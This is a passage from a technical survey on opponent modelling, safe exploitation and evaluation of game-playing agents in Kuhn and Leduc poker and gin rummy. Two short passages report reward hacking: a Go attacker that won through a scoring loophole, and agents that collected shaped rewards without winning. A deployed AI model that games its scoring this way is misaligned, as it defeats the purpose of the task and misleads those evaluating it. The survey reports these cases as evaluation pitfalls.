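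The agent could profit long before its estimate of the opponent was accurate. In matches of up to 400 hands, switching to exploitation at around hand 50 gave close to the best total winnings. An opponent near a boundary is hard to classify, but the responses on either side earn almost the same against that opponent, so choosing the wrong one loses little.

Hoehn and colleagues also varied the prior and the way the agent explored. A prior worth 20 imaginary observations did worse than one worth two, and much worse if it was also centred far from the opponent's real policy. Player 1 could explore without risk by using one of its many equilibrium policies while learning. The agent learned more when it used those with a high bluffing rate. One equilibrium policy never opens with a bet, so an agent using it never finds out how the opponent responds to one. All these policies have zero exploitability,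 so a worst-case score can't show which ones help an agent learn.

### Estimating a mixture of known styles

An agent can learn faster if it has a library of likely styles. Nguyen and colleagues, whose work was discussed earlier, begin by asking what the agent needs to learn. They call two opponent policies observationally equivalent if, however the agent plays, it is as likely to see any given record of a hand against one as against the other. Suppose two Leduc players both fold a jack to the first bet and differ only in how they would have played it in the second round. The agent can never tell them apart by playing, but it doesn't need to, because it earns the same against both and its best responses are the same.

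Strategy Library Mixture Estimation (SLME) assumes that the opponent picks a style from a library before each hand, with fixed probabilities. Suppose the library has an aggressive style that bets 80 percent of the time and a passive style that bets 20 percent, and the opponent has bet in seven hands out of ten and checked in the other three. SLME starts by giving each style a weight of one half. Each bet then counts as 0.8 of a hand for the aggressive style, and each check as 0.2. The average over the ten hands, 0.62, becomes the aggressive style's new weight. Repeating the calculation moves that weight towards 5/6, where the mixture bets exactly 70 percent of the time.

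Given the same record, a Bayesian method that assumes the opponent uses one style throughout would calculate that the aggressive style is 256 times as likely as the cautious one, and would wrongly predict bets in nearly 80 percent of hands. More data would increase its confidence without making its predictions more accurate.

Observation-Induced Strategy Reconstruction (OISR) estimates an opponent's strategy without a library. It calculates how probable each hidden card was in each past hand, weights its counts of the opponent's actions by those probabilities, uses the counts to update its estimate of the strategy, and repeats. To save time, it does this only at information sets that the recorded hands could have reached, and assumes elsewhere that the opponent chooses each action with equal probability.

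Nguyen and colleagues measure regret, which is how much the agent loses by responding to its estimate of the opponent's policy instead of the real one. They normalise this by dividing it by the regret of an agent that assumes the opponent plays at random, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than that assumption. In Leduc, the library had 48 styles, and the algorithms first learned from hands in which the agent had played at random. When some mixture of those styles matched the opponent, SLME's normalised regret was below 0.07 after 47 hands and below 0.01 after 468, which is the number of information sets the opponent has. The single-style Bayesian method got below 0.07 in five hands when the opponent used one style throughout. Against opponents who mixed styles, its normalised regret stayed between 0.07 and 0.15 however many hands it saw.

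SLME still failed against opponents that no mixture matched, even with 46,800 hands. OISR reached 0.058 with that many hands, which is hundreds of times the length of Hoehn and colleagues' matches. When the agents had to learn during 4,680 hands of real play, OISR averaged 0.49 against such opponents, while the library methods and an older estimation method averaged between 1.6 and 3.9. Assuming random play throughout would have worked better than those other methods.

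But the unmatched opponents were an extreme case. Nguyen and colleagues drew each opponent's action probabilities at random, separately for every information set. Averaged over many such opponents, every action is equally likely, so random play is the best assumption an agent could make before the first hand, which makes the benchmark unusually hard to beat. A person whose habits resemble the library without fitting it exactly would be a milder test, but the study included no such opponents.

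The proof that OISR's estimate eventually becomes equivalent to the opponent's policy requires the agent to keep trying every action. When the agent met this condition in the live test by playing at random in a tenth of its decisions, its average regret rose from 0.49 to 1.4. It may have learned more about the opponent, but not enough to make up for the random play within 4,680 hands.

### What a best response risks

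If the agent's estimate of its opponent is wrong, a best response to that estimate may lose more than an equilibrium policy ever would. The Kuhn player who always bets and calls illustrates this. In the second seat, the best response to this player folds the jack, calls with the queen and king, and wins 1/3 of a chip a hand. The opponent never checks, so the agent could do anything after a check, such as always checking too, and still be playing a best response.

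A player who knows this policy can counter it by checking the jack and the queen and betting the king. The jack loses 1 chip. The queen breaks even because it beats the jack and loses to the king for the same stake. The king wins 1 when the jack folds and 2 when the queen calls, an average of 3/2. The counter-strategy therefore wins (−1 + 0 + 3/2)/3 = 1/6 of a chip a hand. Equilibrium play in the agent's seat would win 1/18 a hand, so the agent's exploitability is 1/6 + 1/18 = 2/9.

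Half of this risk gains the agent nothing. If it followed the equilibrium policy after a check, it would still win 1/3 from the constant bettor, but its exploitability would be only 1/9. The remaining 1/9 is the risk it takes by calling every bet with the queen. An agent that computes a best response but ignores situations that never arise in its opponent model may take on both risks.

The same thing happens in full-sized poker. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) recorded about five million hands by each of seven limit Texas hold'em programs, modelled each program from the frequencies of its actions, and computed a best response to each model in a simplified game. The response to A60, a weak program, beat it by 2,170 thousandths of a small bet per hand (mb/h). The same response lost between 305 and 701 mb/h against the other six programs and a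 near-equilibrium player. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mb/h.

Even a modest error in the opponent model could reduce winnings. Two of the programs came from the same algorithm and differed only in how long it had run. The best response to the first won 106 mb/h against it, but the best response to the second won only 75 mb/h against the first.

### The restricted Nash response

Johanson and colleagues proposed a compromise called a restricted Nash response, which is the agent's strategy in an equilibrium of a modified game. Before each hand of this game, a weighted coin that the agent can't see is flipped. With probability *p* the opponent must follow the agent's model of it, and otherwise it may play as it likes. At *p* = 0 the response is an ordinary equilibrium policy, and at *p* = 1 it is a best response to the model.

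In the Kuhn example, the agent starts to call every bet with the queen once *p* passes 1/3. The constant bettor bets the jack and the king equally often, and the free opponent bets the king. At *p* = 1/3, one bet in four comes from a jack even if the free opponent never bluffs, which is the proportion at which calling becomes worthwhile. The free opponent can also check, so as long as *p* is below 1, the agent has a reason to play well after a check. Its exploitability is therefore 1/9 instead of the 2/9 that a careless best response can have.

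No policy with the same exploitability or less can win more from the model. Suppose the restricted response has exploitability ε. The free opponent plays the best possible counter to it, so the agent's average result in the modified game is

$$p\,u(\text{model})+(1-p)(v-\varepsilon)$$

where *u*(model) is what it earns against the model and *v* is the value of the game. A rival policy with exploitability of at most ε would get at least *v* − ε against the free opponent. If it also earned more against the model, its total would be higher, and the restricted response would not have been the agent's best choice in the modified game.

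Each value of *p* gives one point on a curve of winnings against exploitability. In the Kuhn example, every extra chip won from the constant bettor adds half a chip of exploitability. In larger games, the first steps away from equilibrium add much less exploitability per chip won than the last. Li and Huang plotted the curve for an agent playing Leduc against an opponent who calls too often, assuming the agent knew the opponent's exact policy. At *p* = 0.5, the agent gained 46 percent as much as a best response would, with 6 percent of a best response's exploitability.

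Johanson and colleagues chose *p* separately for each of their seven programs so that the response's exploitability would be about 100 mb/h in the simplified game. The restricted response to A60 won 582 mb/h from it, about a quarter of what the best response had won. But it lost at most 45 mb/h to any other program and averaged 78 over all eight opponents, compared with −142 for the best response. For the two programs from the same algorithm, using the model of the wrong one now lost 6 mb/h instead of 31.

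They also tested against held-out opponents. During each 1,000-hand match, an adaptive player chose among four counter-strategies, each built against a different program. When the counter-strategies were best responses, the player won more on average than a near-equilibrium policy against those four programs, but only because it won so much from one of them. It did poorly against the two held-out programs, which other teams had written. With restricted responses, it won more than the near-equilibrium policy from both. The best responses had overfitted to their models, and the restricted ones generalised better.

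Using a single *p* means trusting every part of the model equally, although the agent may have seen some situations hundreds of times and others never. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, by Johanson and Bowling, therefore applies the restriction separately at each information set. The agent can then rely on its model where it has data and guard against any opponent elsewhere.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

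A restricted response accepts some exploitability from the first hand. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) uses a stricter standard, under which the agent must average at least the value of the game over the whole match, whatever the opponent does. The agent can still exploit mistakes under this standard if it risks only what it has won from the opponent's earlier mistakes.

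The constant bettor makes such a mistake whenever it bets the queen, which gives an equilibrium player in the second seat an extra 1/18 of a chip a hand on average. After two hands, the agent has gained 1/9 more than the value of the game, which is exactly the exploitability of calling every bet with the queen. It can now safely call this way for one hand. If the opponent switches to the perfect counter-strategy, the agent's average falls only to the value of the game. If the opponent keeps betting every card, the agent earns 5/18 more than the value in that hand and can continue.

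An agent can safely risk only what it has gained in expectation from the opponent's mistakes. If it also gambled chips won through lucky cards, its average winnings would fall below the value of the game. Hidden cards make these gains hard to measure. A bet with the queen looks the same as a bet with the king until the showdown, so the agent can count only gains from mistakes that it can establish.

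The stricter standard also rules out exploiting many weak players. None of Hoehn and colleagues' six opponents ever loses anything to an equilibrium policy, even though a best response would win more from each of them. An agent that plays the equilibrium until its opponent gives something away would therefore never start exploiting them. The StratFormer test opponents would cause much the same problem in Leduc, since they roughly break even with an equilibrium player.

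Safe exploitation also requires the agent to know an equilibrium, which nobody can compute exactly for the largest games. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) extends safe exploitation to approximate equilibria. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) redefines safety so that an exact equilibrium is no longer the benchmark.

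### A certificate for every policy played

Li and Huang's method, confidence-scheduled restricted responses, lets the user set a limit on exploitability, which was 0.15 chips a hand in Leduc. Before playing a new policy, the agent computes the policy's exploitability, which Li and Huang call a certificate, and rejects the policy if the certificate exceeds the limit.

The agent begins with an equilibrium policy. It sorts the opponent's decisions into 12 groups, such as holding a pair and facing a bet in the second round, and counts the actions in each. At six points in an 800-hand session, it compares the action frequencies with those of an equilibrium player. Its confidence intervals remain valid however often it checks, with at most a 5 percent chance of any false alarm during the session. The agent treats a deviation as real only if the whole interval lies more than 10 percentage points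 from the equilibrium frequency, and then assumes the smallest deviation the interval allows. It solves for a restricted response to this cautious model, computes the certificate, and adjusts *p* to fit the budget.

The certificate doesn't depend on the opponent model. If *B* is the certificate of the current policy, the agent's expected result is at least *v* − *B* in every hand, even against an opponent who knows the policy and has set a trap. A wrong model may therefore cause the agent to miss opportunities, but the expected loss stays within the budget. This holds only if the agent plays exactly the policy it checked and can compute an exact best response, which takes about three milliseconds in Leduc. The computed value of the game must also be accurate, since any error in it adds to the possible loss. The guarantee applies to average results, so bad luck can still cause larger losses,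 and a budget of 0.15 permits an expected loss of 120 chips over 800 hands.

The limit on false alarms also assumes that the opponent's strategy is fixed and that the agent's guesses about hidden cards add no further error. If these assumptions fail, the agent may try to exploit a habit that doesn't exist, though it will still stay within its budget.

The table gives the results for Leduc, averaged over the concentrated and diffuse sets of opponents from the previous section. The gains are in chips per hand above equilibrium play, over the last fifth of each session.

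| Method | Gain | Highest exploitability of any policy played |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the opponent's real policy | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Best response to the model in half the hands, equilibrium in the rest | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response with a certificate | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Restricted response with *p* fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Equilibrium until test hands prove profitable, then a best response | 0.034 | Not certified |

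Alternating between a best response and equilibrium play earned slightly more than the certified method but was nearly 14 times as exploitable. The opponent model in these tests stays close to equilibrium, and a best response to such a model can be an extreme policy, as with StratFormer's mild opponents. Playing that policy in only half the hands roughly halves the exploitability, whereas a restricted response avoids the extreme policy.

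The certificate contributed less to these results than the restricted response did. With *p* fixed at 0.5 and no certificate, the agent earned almost as much and happened to stay within the budget. On a smaller set of six opponents, a fixed *p* of 0.7 reached an exploitability of 0.248. With the certificate, the user doesn't have to find an acceptable *p* by trial and error.

Li and Huang also checked 36,000 hands against adaptive opponents in three games and found no loss beyond the certificate, within a numerical tolerance of 0.005 chips. They compared exact expected results with exact best responses, so a larger loss would have contradicted the mathematics, and the check is therefore evidence that the program works as intended. It also shows that the bound is tight, because the agent's worst loss in a hand against an opponent who computed a new best response after every change was 0.0633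 chips, exactly the certificate at that point. The opponent who set a trap by playing badly won only 0.009 chips a hand, compared with 1.25 against the version without a budget.

Caution slows the agent down. Confirming that an opponent takes some action 28 percent of the time instead of 10 percent requires about 1,000 observations, but 800 hands provide only 40 to 155 in each group. In a separate test with a slightly different confidence interval, there were twelve opponents with small deviations. The agent had begun to exploit one of them after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000. Exploiting two of those seven was a mistake, and the agent lost about 0.002 chips a hand by doing so.

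An agent can miss even an opponent's large mistakes if they are rare. In a five-rank version of Leduc, Li and Huang tested the agent against three opponents from whom a best response would win at least 1.30 chips a hand, and the agent gained nothing in 800 hands. They deliberately made the test hard by choosing opponents whose mistakes occur in situations that seldom come up. Still, the result shows that how much an opponent can lose is a poor guide to how soon an agent will find the weakness.

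### What an evaluation should report

To judge an agent that exploits its opponents, we need to know its gain over equilibrium play against each opponent, its loss to the strongest counter-strategy, and the number of hands it needed. Southey and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues report the number of hands and either winnings or regret, but not how exploitable the responses were. Their results can't show whether an agent took the kind of unnecessary risk that doubled the exploitability of the Kuhn best response.

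The reported gain should include the hands the agent plays while it is still learning. Li and Huang's main figures come from the last 160 hands of each session, when the agent has learned most of what it will learn. Someone choosing an agent for a 200-hand match would need to know its total winnings from the first hand onward, and when that total overtakes what an equilibrium policy would have won. If the experimenter knows the opponent's policy, they can compute the expected result of every policy the agent used, which removes the luck of the deal from the comparison.

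An adaptive agent's exploitability changes with its policy, so the experimenter should compute it after each policy change and report the highest value, along with the opponent the agent had adapted to. An agent may adopt a far riskier policy against a maniac than against a cautious player, and an average over both would hide this.

The number of hands needs to accompany any claim that an agent failed to adapt, since the agent may only have needed more evidence.

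## Grading gin rummy agents without a known optimum

The certificates in the previous section depend on computing an exact best response, which takes a small fraction of a second in Leduc but is infeasible in gin rummy. Researchers therefore grade gin rummy agents by having them play matches, but matches against random players or an agent's own copies reveal little. Kelidari and colleagues trained one agent with a reward that favoured knocking and another with one that favoured gin. Against a random player, the first won 99.4 percent of games and the second 98.3 percent, so this test can barely distinguish between competent agents.

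### A rule-based expert as the yardstick

Kelidari and colleagues' solution was to write a fixed reference opponent, which they call the expert, and to grade every agent by its win rate against it. The expert lists every way of arranging its hand into melds and picks the one with the least deadwood. This is the only part of its play that is provably optimal, and simple rules cover the rest:

- It takes the face-up card only if that lowers the deadwood it can reach, and otherwise draws from the stock.
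- It discards the card that leaves the least deadwood, and the highest such card if there is a tie.
- It knocks as soon as the rules allow, and goes gin only if that requires no waiting.

The sample hand from Maravich and colleagues has 8 points of deadwood, and any of three cards would complete gin. The expert would knock at once with this hand, regardless of what the opponent might hold.

The expert can play 600 games in about two minutes, but stronger references can be much slower. In *IRumAI*, Mohan (2026) trained an agent for Indian rummy, a thirteen-card relative of gin rummy, and graded it against a search-based player that takes more than two seconds per move.

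### One change at a time

Kelidari and colleagues did more than a hundred training runs, changing one factor at a time. The table shows some of the results as percentages of games won against the expert. Training recipes and budgets differ between rows, so only the two figures within a row can be compared with each other.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| PPO replaced by TRPO | 15.0 | 22.5 |
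| Raw card grid replaced by a learned summary | about 15 | 6 to 14 |
| Plain network replaced by a convolutional one | 26.7 | 31.1 |
| Memory of earlier turns added | 19.2 | 24.3 |
| Plain network replaced by one with attention | 21 | 17 |
| Opponent's hand shown to the agent | 25.5 | 24.7 |

TRPO, a relative of PPO that puts a firmer limit on how far each update can move the policy, did better with both random seeds tested. The convolutional network's advantage is less certain because the error margins for the different network types overlap.

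Four other choices helped: rewarding knocks more than gin, making the training opponents gradually harder, starting from an already strong agent, and keeping the best saved copy instead of the last. The opponents were random players at first, then past copies of the agent, then a mixture that included the current agent. Without such a schedule, training against past copies broke down after about ten million steps.

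An agent combining all five improvements won 34.2 percent of 2,000 games against the expert. The best earlier self-play agent, which the paper calls the champion, won about 30 percent. The expert won at most 65.8 percent of games against the new agent, though the paper gives the expert's win rate against every agent as 70 to 99 percent.

Rewarding the agent for small improvements over the next few moves made it collect those rewards without winning. Training it to copy a language model's moves produced an agent that won almost no games. Using a language model as a live training opponent failed because the model took 9 to 27 seconds per move. One such model beat a self-play agent three games to two, so a faster model might still make a useful training partner.

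### Does early knocking win?

Kelidari and colleagues designed the expert to knock early, so its success alone doesn't show that early knocking is right. It goes gin in fewer than 2 percent of its games. When they made it hold out for gin instead, its win rate against the champion fell from 70 to 15 percent.

They also point out that agents rarely went gin against the expert, even when the reward for gin was three times that for a knock. This is weaker evidence, because an opponent who knocks at the first opportunity leaves little time to complete gin. An agent could pursue gin as much as before and still seldom complete it.

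The result of the knocking test may depend on how the study counted wins. It counted a game as won if the agent's score was positive, but the paper doesn't specify which score. In PettingZoo's version of gin rummy, which the study used, the player who knocks receives 0.5, and the reward table lists no undercut. If the study used these rewards, a player who knocked with 9 points of deadwood won even when the opponent had 3. Under the rules that Maravich and colleagues use, the opponent would score 31 points. A player waiting for gin often has very little deadwood and would undercut many early knocks, so leaving out the undercut removes one of the main benefits of waiting.

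When the stock runs out, both players receive a negative reward, so neither would win. Some of the fall from 70 to 15 percent could therefore come from unfinished hands. The test shows that early knocking wins more games by this count, but not that it would earn more points under the usual rules.

Work from a 2021 student research challenge to write gin rummy programs suggests that the scoring matters a good deal. In *Extracting Learned Discard and Knocking Strategies from a Gin Rummy Bot*, Goldstein, Astudillo Guerra and colleagues (2021) used a sampled form of CFR to approximate an equilibrium for the decision to knock. They fixed the rules for drawing and discarding to keep the problem manageable. The knocking policy depended only on the player's deadwood, the size of the stock and the lowest card the opponent had discarded.

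When gin and an undercut each earned a 25-point bonus, the policy usually declined to knock. Once eight cards had gone from the stock, it knocked less than 8 percent of the time when it could. When the bonuses were 20 points for gin and 10 for an undercut, it was about 11 times as likely to knock, averaged over different amounts of deadwood.

The probabilities in these policies jump up and down, which suggests too little training or a missing feature, such as how close the hand is to gin. Goldstein and colleagues' complete agent won 75.8 percent of 100,000 games against a simple player that always knocks when it can, but the two also drew and discarded differently. Still, the policies differ enough between bonus rules to make an expert that always knocks a questionable standard for gin rummy in general.

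### Why the agents stopped at about 34 percent

The versions of Kelidari and colleagues' paper differ on what limits the agents. In the abstract of the online listing, they report 36 percent for the best agent and attribute the limit to missing information, since the agent can't see the opponent's cards. They argue the same in an earlier draft. The later full text, where the figure is 34.2 percent, contains two strong reasons to doubt that explanation.

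The expert uses only its hand and the top discard, both of which the agents can see, and it wins about half its games against a copy of itself. An agent that learned to play exactly like the expert would therefore score about 50 percent. Missing information may limit how far an agent can rise above 50 percent, but it can't explain why these agents stayed near 34 percent.

The other reason is that the agent did no better when it also received the opponent's hand as input (last row of the table).

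The case for missing information rested largely on a search program. The "fair" version dealt the unseen cards at random before each simulated game, or rollout. It won 10 percent of games against the expert with 10 rollouts per move, and 26 percent with 120. An all-seeing version, which searched from the true state of the game, won 41 and 85 percent with the same numbers of rollouts. The earlier draft treats the gap between 26 and 85 percent as the value of the hidden information.

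That gap also reflects weaknesses in the fair search. It treats every possible deal of the unseen cards as equally likely, although a player's discards are evidence about the rest of their hand. It also has to average over many deals. With 11 cards to choose from, 120 rollouts allow only about 11 per discard, each with a different deal, so the better discard can easily score worse by luck. The all-seeing search runs every rollout on the real deal. The fair search was still improving at the highest number of rollouts, and a search that inferred likely hands might do better with the same number.

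If the "true state" includes the order of the stock, the all-seeing search also had access to the cards it would draw. The agent that was shown the opponent's hand did not have this information, so the two experiments may not have tested the same advantage.

A search program can use the opponent's cards immediately when it simulates what happens after each move, whereas a network has to learn from wins and losses how those cards should change its play. The network's failure to improve shows that this training did not teach it to win more often with the information, but a better learner could still benefit from it. An experimenter could check whether the network used the cards at all by replacing the opponent's real hand with a random one in the network's input during the test. If the win rate stayed the same, the network had probably ignored the cards.

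Another entry in the 2021 challenge provides some evidence that even an estimate of the hand is useful. In *Opponent Hand Estimation in Gin Rummy Using Deep Neural Networks*, Mishra and Aggarwal trained a network to predict the probability that the opponent holds each card, using inputs that included the cards the opponent had picked up, declined and discarded. The ten cards it rated most likely included about 38 percent of those the opponent held. Picking ten of the 41 unseen cards at random at the start of a hand would find 24 percent, though random guesses become more accurate as more cards become visible.

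Their agent used these probabilities to avoid discards that would help the opponent and to judge what it might draw from the stock. It won 57 percent of 1,500 games against an otherwise identical agent that treated all unseen cards as equally likely. The comparison somewhat favours the network, because Mishra and Aggarwal tuned the agent's other settings to work with it, and the opponent used those settings without it. The network had also learned from games between closely related agents, so an opponent with different discarding habits could mislead it. The 57 percent doesn't show how well the agent would play against such an opponent.

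Mohan's Indian rummy agent received no separate estimate of the opponent's hand, but its network seems to have formed one. A linear model could recover information about the opponent's cards from the network's internal activity, though this doesn't show that the agent used that information to choose its moves.

Mohan's agent suggests other possible causes of the 34 percent limit. Its input marks which cards already form melds and which unseen cards would complete one, while Kelidari and colleagues' agents had to learn this from a plain grid of cards. It also trained on about 330 million decisions, compared with two million steps in many of Kelidari and colleagues' controlled runs. Their agents may have been held back more by too little training, or by having no help with finding melds, than by not knowing the opponent's hand. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which explanation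 is right.

### What one reference opponent can hide

The expert took no part in training, but it influenced which agents the study reported. Kelidari and colleagues saved a copy of the agent at regular intervals and kept the one that won most often against the expert. They also used the expert to decide which training methods to combine. This somewhat inflates the final score and may favour agents that happen to suit this opponent. A second reference opponent, used only once at the end, would give a less biased score.

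An agent can also become familiar with an opponent by training on its recorded games. Mohan's agent won 53.9 percent against the strongest search-based player, which it never faced during reinforcement learning. But before that stage, the agent had learned to imitate moves from 10,000 games that player had played against itself. Although the agent surpassed a player it began by copying, that player was not held out, so the result doesn't show that the agent can handle an unfamiliar opponent.

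A win rate against one opponent may not predict results against another. In Kelidari and colleagues' tests, the basic TRPO agent won 50.5 percent of its games against the champion, but it won 22.5 percent against the expert, while the champion won about 30 percent against the same expert. The final agent won 51.4 percent of its games against the champion, but its win rate against the expert was about four points higher than the champion's.

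Games against the expert don't test some skills, because the expert ignores what its opponent is collecting. If an agent openly picks up two kings, the expert will still discard a third king when that leaves it with the least deadwood. A more attentive player would keep the king. An agent can therefore do well against the expert without learning to conceal its plans, and may lose much of its advantage against someone who watches the discard pile.

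### The Leduc check

Kelidari and colleagues repeated their grading method in Leduc, where CFR gave them a reference player with an exploitability of only 0.026. Over eight random seeds, a tabular Q-learning agent trained in self-play averaged −0.085 per hand against it, while random play averaged about −0.78. The Q-learner came close to a tie, assuming the players swapped seats as they did in gin rummy. This assumption matters because an equilibrium player who always acted first would also average almost exactly −0.085.

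A near tie with such a player is not evidence of low exploitability, as the example of the Kuhn player who always calls with the queen showed. Schmid and colleagues' tabular Q-learning agents in Leduc were more exploitable than a player who folds to every bet. Kelidari and colleagues' agent may be less exploitable, but we can't determine that from its match result. Computing an exact best response to the agent would settle this, and would also show whether grading by a reference opponent ranks Leduc agents in the same order as exploitability.

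In *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020), an A2C agent playing Leduc lost 0.72 chips per hand to a near-equilibrium player and 2.39 to a best response. A random player loses 2.37 to a best response, so the trained agent was slightly more exploitable than random play.

### Training an opponent to beat the agent

When a game is too large to compute an exact best response, an evaluator can freeze the agent and train an attacker against it. Because the agent no longer changes, training the attacker is an ordinary single-player learning problem. The evaluator then has the two play new games and reports the attacker's average winnings. If the game is zero-sum and the players swap seats, this average is a lower bound on the agent's exploitability, since a best response would win at least as much.

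Using an attacker to measure how exploitable an agent is requires zero-sum scoring, and PettingZoo's gin rummy rewards are not zero-sum. When a player knocks, one player can gain 0.5 while the other loses 0.3. An evaluator could instead use the difference in points, or count a win as 1 and a loss as −1. The attacker must also see only what a real player would see, so the all-seeing search's 85 percent result against the expert doesn't measure how exploitable the expert is.

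Timbers and colleagues' attacker combines search with a neural network. To choose a move, it repeatedly draws a possible hand for the agent and simulates play from there. It draws hands according to how likely they are after the moves so far, which it works out from the agent's known policy. The network estimates the value of positions that the simulations don't play out. The attacker then picks its move according to how often the search tried each one. The network trains on the search results and game outcomes, so later searches start from better estimates.

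The attacker was tested on players whose exact exploitability could be calculated. The poker games in the table are no-limit Texas hold'em with four betting options.

| Game | Player under attack | Share of exploitability found |
|---|---|---|
| Leduc | Random | 86% |
| Leduc | A2C agent | 93% |
| Texas hold'em | Always folds | 100% |
| Texas hold'em | Random | 99% |
| Texas hold'em | Always calls | 69% |

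The attacker missed almost a third of the available winnings against a player that always calls, which is one of the simplest weaknesses a poker player can have. An older attack designed for poker found 99 percent against the same player but only 65 percent against the random one. It searches a short way ahead and assumes that the opponent will call from then on, which is true only of the player that always calls.

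The attacker's method of drawing hands would be hard to use in gin rummy. It requires a probability for every hand the agent might hold, and there are about 1.1 billion possible hands after the deal. At a third of a millisecond per evaluation, the speed Mohan reports for the Indian rummy network on one processor core, a single update would take about four days. An evaluator could use a sample of likely hands or train an attacker without search. Either would still give a valid lower bound, because the bound comes from the games the attacker actually plays, but a weaker attacker would usually give a lower one.

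### When an attack fails

A failed attack may mean that the agent is sound or that the attacker learned badly. Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker that learned to beat a chess agent saved after 50,000 training steps, but not copies saved after 100,000 or more. They believe the attacker never won a game against the later copies and so had no successes to learn from. The chess agent was not especially strong, since without search its network couldn't beat the lowest level of Stockfish, a standard chess program.

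Starting the attacker as a competent player may avoid this problem. Timbers and colleagues suggest first training the attacker's network on games that the agents play against each other. In gin rummy, the attacker could begin by imitating the expert, which already beats the trained agents, and then learn to exploit a particular agent.

Attack settings that work well on one agent can fail on another. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) studied agents that control simulated robots while an attacker slightly alters what the agents observe. They trained agents with six defensive methods and ran an attack against each agent with 432 combinations of settings. The strongest 5 percent of combinations overlapped little between agents, so an evaluator who tuned the attack on one agent and reused it on another would tend to overestimate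 the second agent's robustness.

The type of attack also mattered. One agent controlling a walking robot scored about 5,780 points when it wasn't attacked, 4,700 under the strongest attack of one type and 1,620 under the strongest of another. Andam and colleagues also found that an agent with the best average score across all attacks could still fail catastrophically under a few of them. To estimate worst-case performance, an evaluator should report the score under the most successful attack, not the average.

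These figures don't carry over directly to card games, where an attacker can't alter what the agent sees and has to win with legal moves, but the need to tune the attacker probably does. Timbers and colleagues found that the number of simulations per move had a massive effect on their attacker in the hidden-information games. If an evaluator compares two gin rummy agents, each should face attackers tuned against it, with the same budget for tuning and training. Otherwise, the agent whose attackers got less tuning and training may look safer.

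The evaluator should also run the attack on an agent with a known weakness. One could alter a gin rummy agent so that it always discards a king when it has one, then see whether the attacker learns to collect kings. If it doesn't, its failure against the original agent is very weak evidence that the original is hard to exploit. If it does, we know only that the attacker can find weaknesses of that kind.

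Successful attacks need checking as well. Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker that beat a strong Go agent however much the agent searched, although the attacker took longer to find the weakness when the agent searched more. It won by exploiting how the software scored the final board. Human players would have removed the dead stones and counted the game as a win for the agent. An attacker trained on PettingZoo's gin rummy rewards could find a similar loophole by making risky knocks that an opponent would undercut under the usual rules.

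## Changing the rules, the deck or the wording

All the tests so far used the same rules in training and testing, so one equilibrium could serve as the reference throughout. Changing the rules gives the game a new equilibrium, which someone has to compute before the scores mean much. But it also lets the experimenter test whether an agent has learned anything that holds beyond one game.

If the antes in Kuhn poker double from one chip to two while the bet stays at one, a player facing a bet pays one chip for a chance at five instead of three. Calling becomes more attractive, so bluffing becomes less profitable. The table shows how Player 2's equilibrium policy changes.

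| Player 2 at equilibrium | Standard Kuhn | Antes doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Calls a bet with the queen | 1/3 | 3/5 |
| Bluffs with the jack after a check | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| Average winnings per hand | 1/18 | 1/30 |

A perfect Player 2 now wins 40 percent less per hand, although they play as well as before. A Player 2 who keeps to the old equilibrium has an exploitability of 1/5 of a chip per hand in the new game. Player 1's best response is to bet every jack and king, check every queen, and call with the queen if Player 2 bets. Player 1 then wins 1/6 of a chip per hand, instead of losing 1/30 against perfect play.

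As in the standard game, a match against an equilibrium player would not reveal this mistake, because the old policy would still win 1/30 a hand. After a rule change, an evaluator therefore needs to recompute the best response as well as the equilibrium.

The evaluator also has to decide whether the agent may train again under the new rules. The test measures how well the old policy works under those rules if the agent doesn't retrain, and mainly measures the learning method if it does.

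### Larger decks and missing actions

In *When Actions Disappear*, Kujur (2026) changed both the deck and the legal actions in Leduc. The decks had 3, 5, 10 or 20 ranks, with two cards of each. A larger deck calls for a different strategy because pairs become rare. The public card matches a player's private card one time in five with a six-card deck, but one time in 39 with a forty-card deck.

Kujur trained a separate DQN agent for each deck, so no policy had to carry over from a small deck to a large one. After normal self-play training, an adversary began to remove some of the first player's legal actions, always leaving at least one. In one condition, it removed actions at random. In another, a second network learned which action to remove in each situation to maximise the player's losses. The table gives the first player's average result in chips per hand.

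| Ranks in deck | No removal | Random removal | Learned removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.10 | −1.17 | −2.57 |
| 5 | −0.15 | −0.60 | −2.74 |
| 10 | −0.18 | −0.68 | −3.19 |
| 20 | −0.09 | −0.63 | −3.00 |

Which actions were removed mattered more than how many. In a separate test in six-card Leduc, removing actions chosen by a learned method in about 65 situations cost the player 2.32 chips a hand, while removing random actions in the same number of situations cost 1.03.

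Kujur interprets the results as showing that learned removal does more damage, relative to random removal, as the game grows. The ratio rises from 2.2 with three ranks to 4.6 with five, but then barely changes, reaching 4.8 with twenty. The three-rank game may also differ from the others in more than its deck. Ignoring suits, a player in Leduc with *N* ranks has 3*N* + 15*N*² information sets. This formula gives 390 for five ranks, close to the 389 Kujur lists, but 144 for three ranks, where Kujur lists about 50.

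The DQN agents went on training for at least 10,000 hands while the adversary removed their actions, so their scores don't show how an unprepared policy would cope. Kujur tested that separately, with Q-learning agents in six-card Leduc:

| When the adversary removed actions | Result |
|---|---|
| Never | +0.05 |
| Only in the test | −0.58 |
| During further training and in the test | −2.65 |
| During training from scratch and in the test | −2.71 |

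Kujur describes the last two results as a failure to adapt. But the opponent was training too, and it had time to learn how to exploit a player with missing options. That would explain why the first player did worse after practising under the new rules than when it played under them without practice.

Some of the loss is also unavoidable because the player has fewer options. Every decision in Kuhn poker has two legal actions, so removing one leaves no choice. Under the removals that Kujur's adversary learned, the first player must check the jack and then call any bet, bet the queen, and check the king and then fold to any bet. Against a best response, this player loses 2 chips with the jack, an average of 1/2 with the queen and 1 with the king, or 7/6 a hand overall. Kujur's Q-learning agents lost 0.98 when the adversary could remove an action in every situation, and no learning method could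 have reduced that loss because the agents had no decisions left to make.

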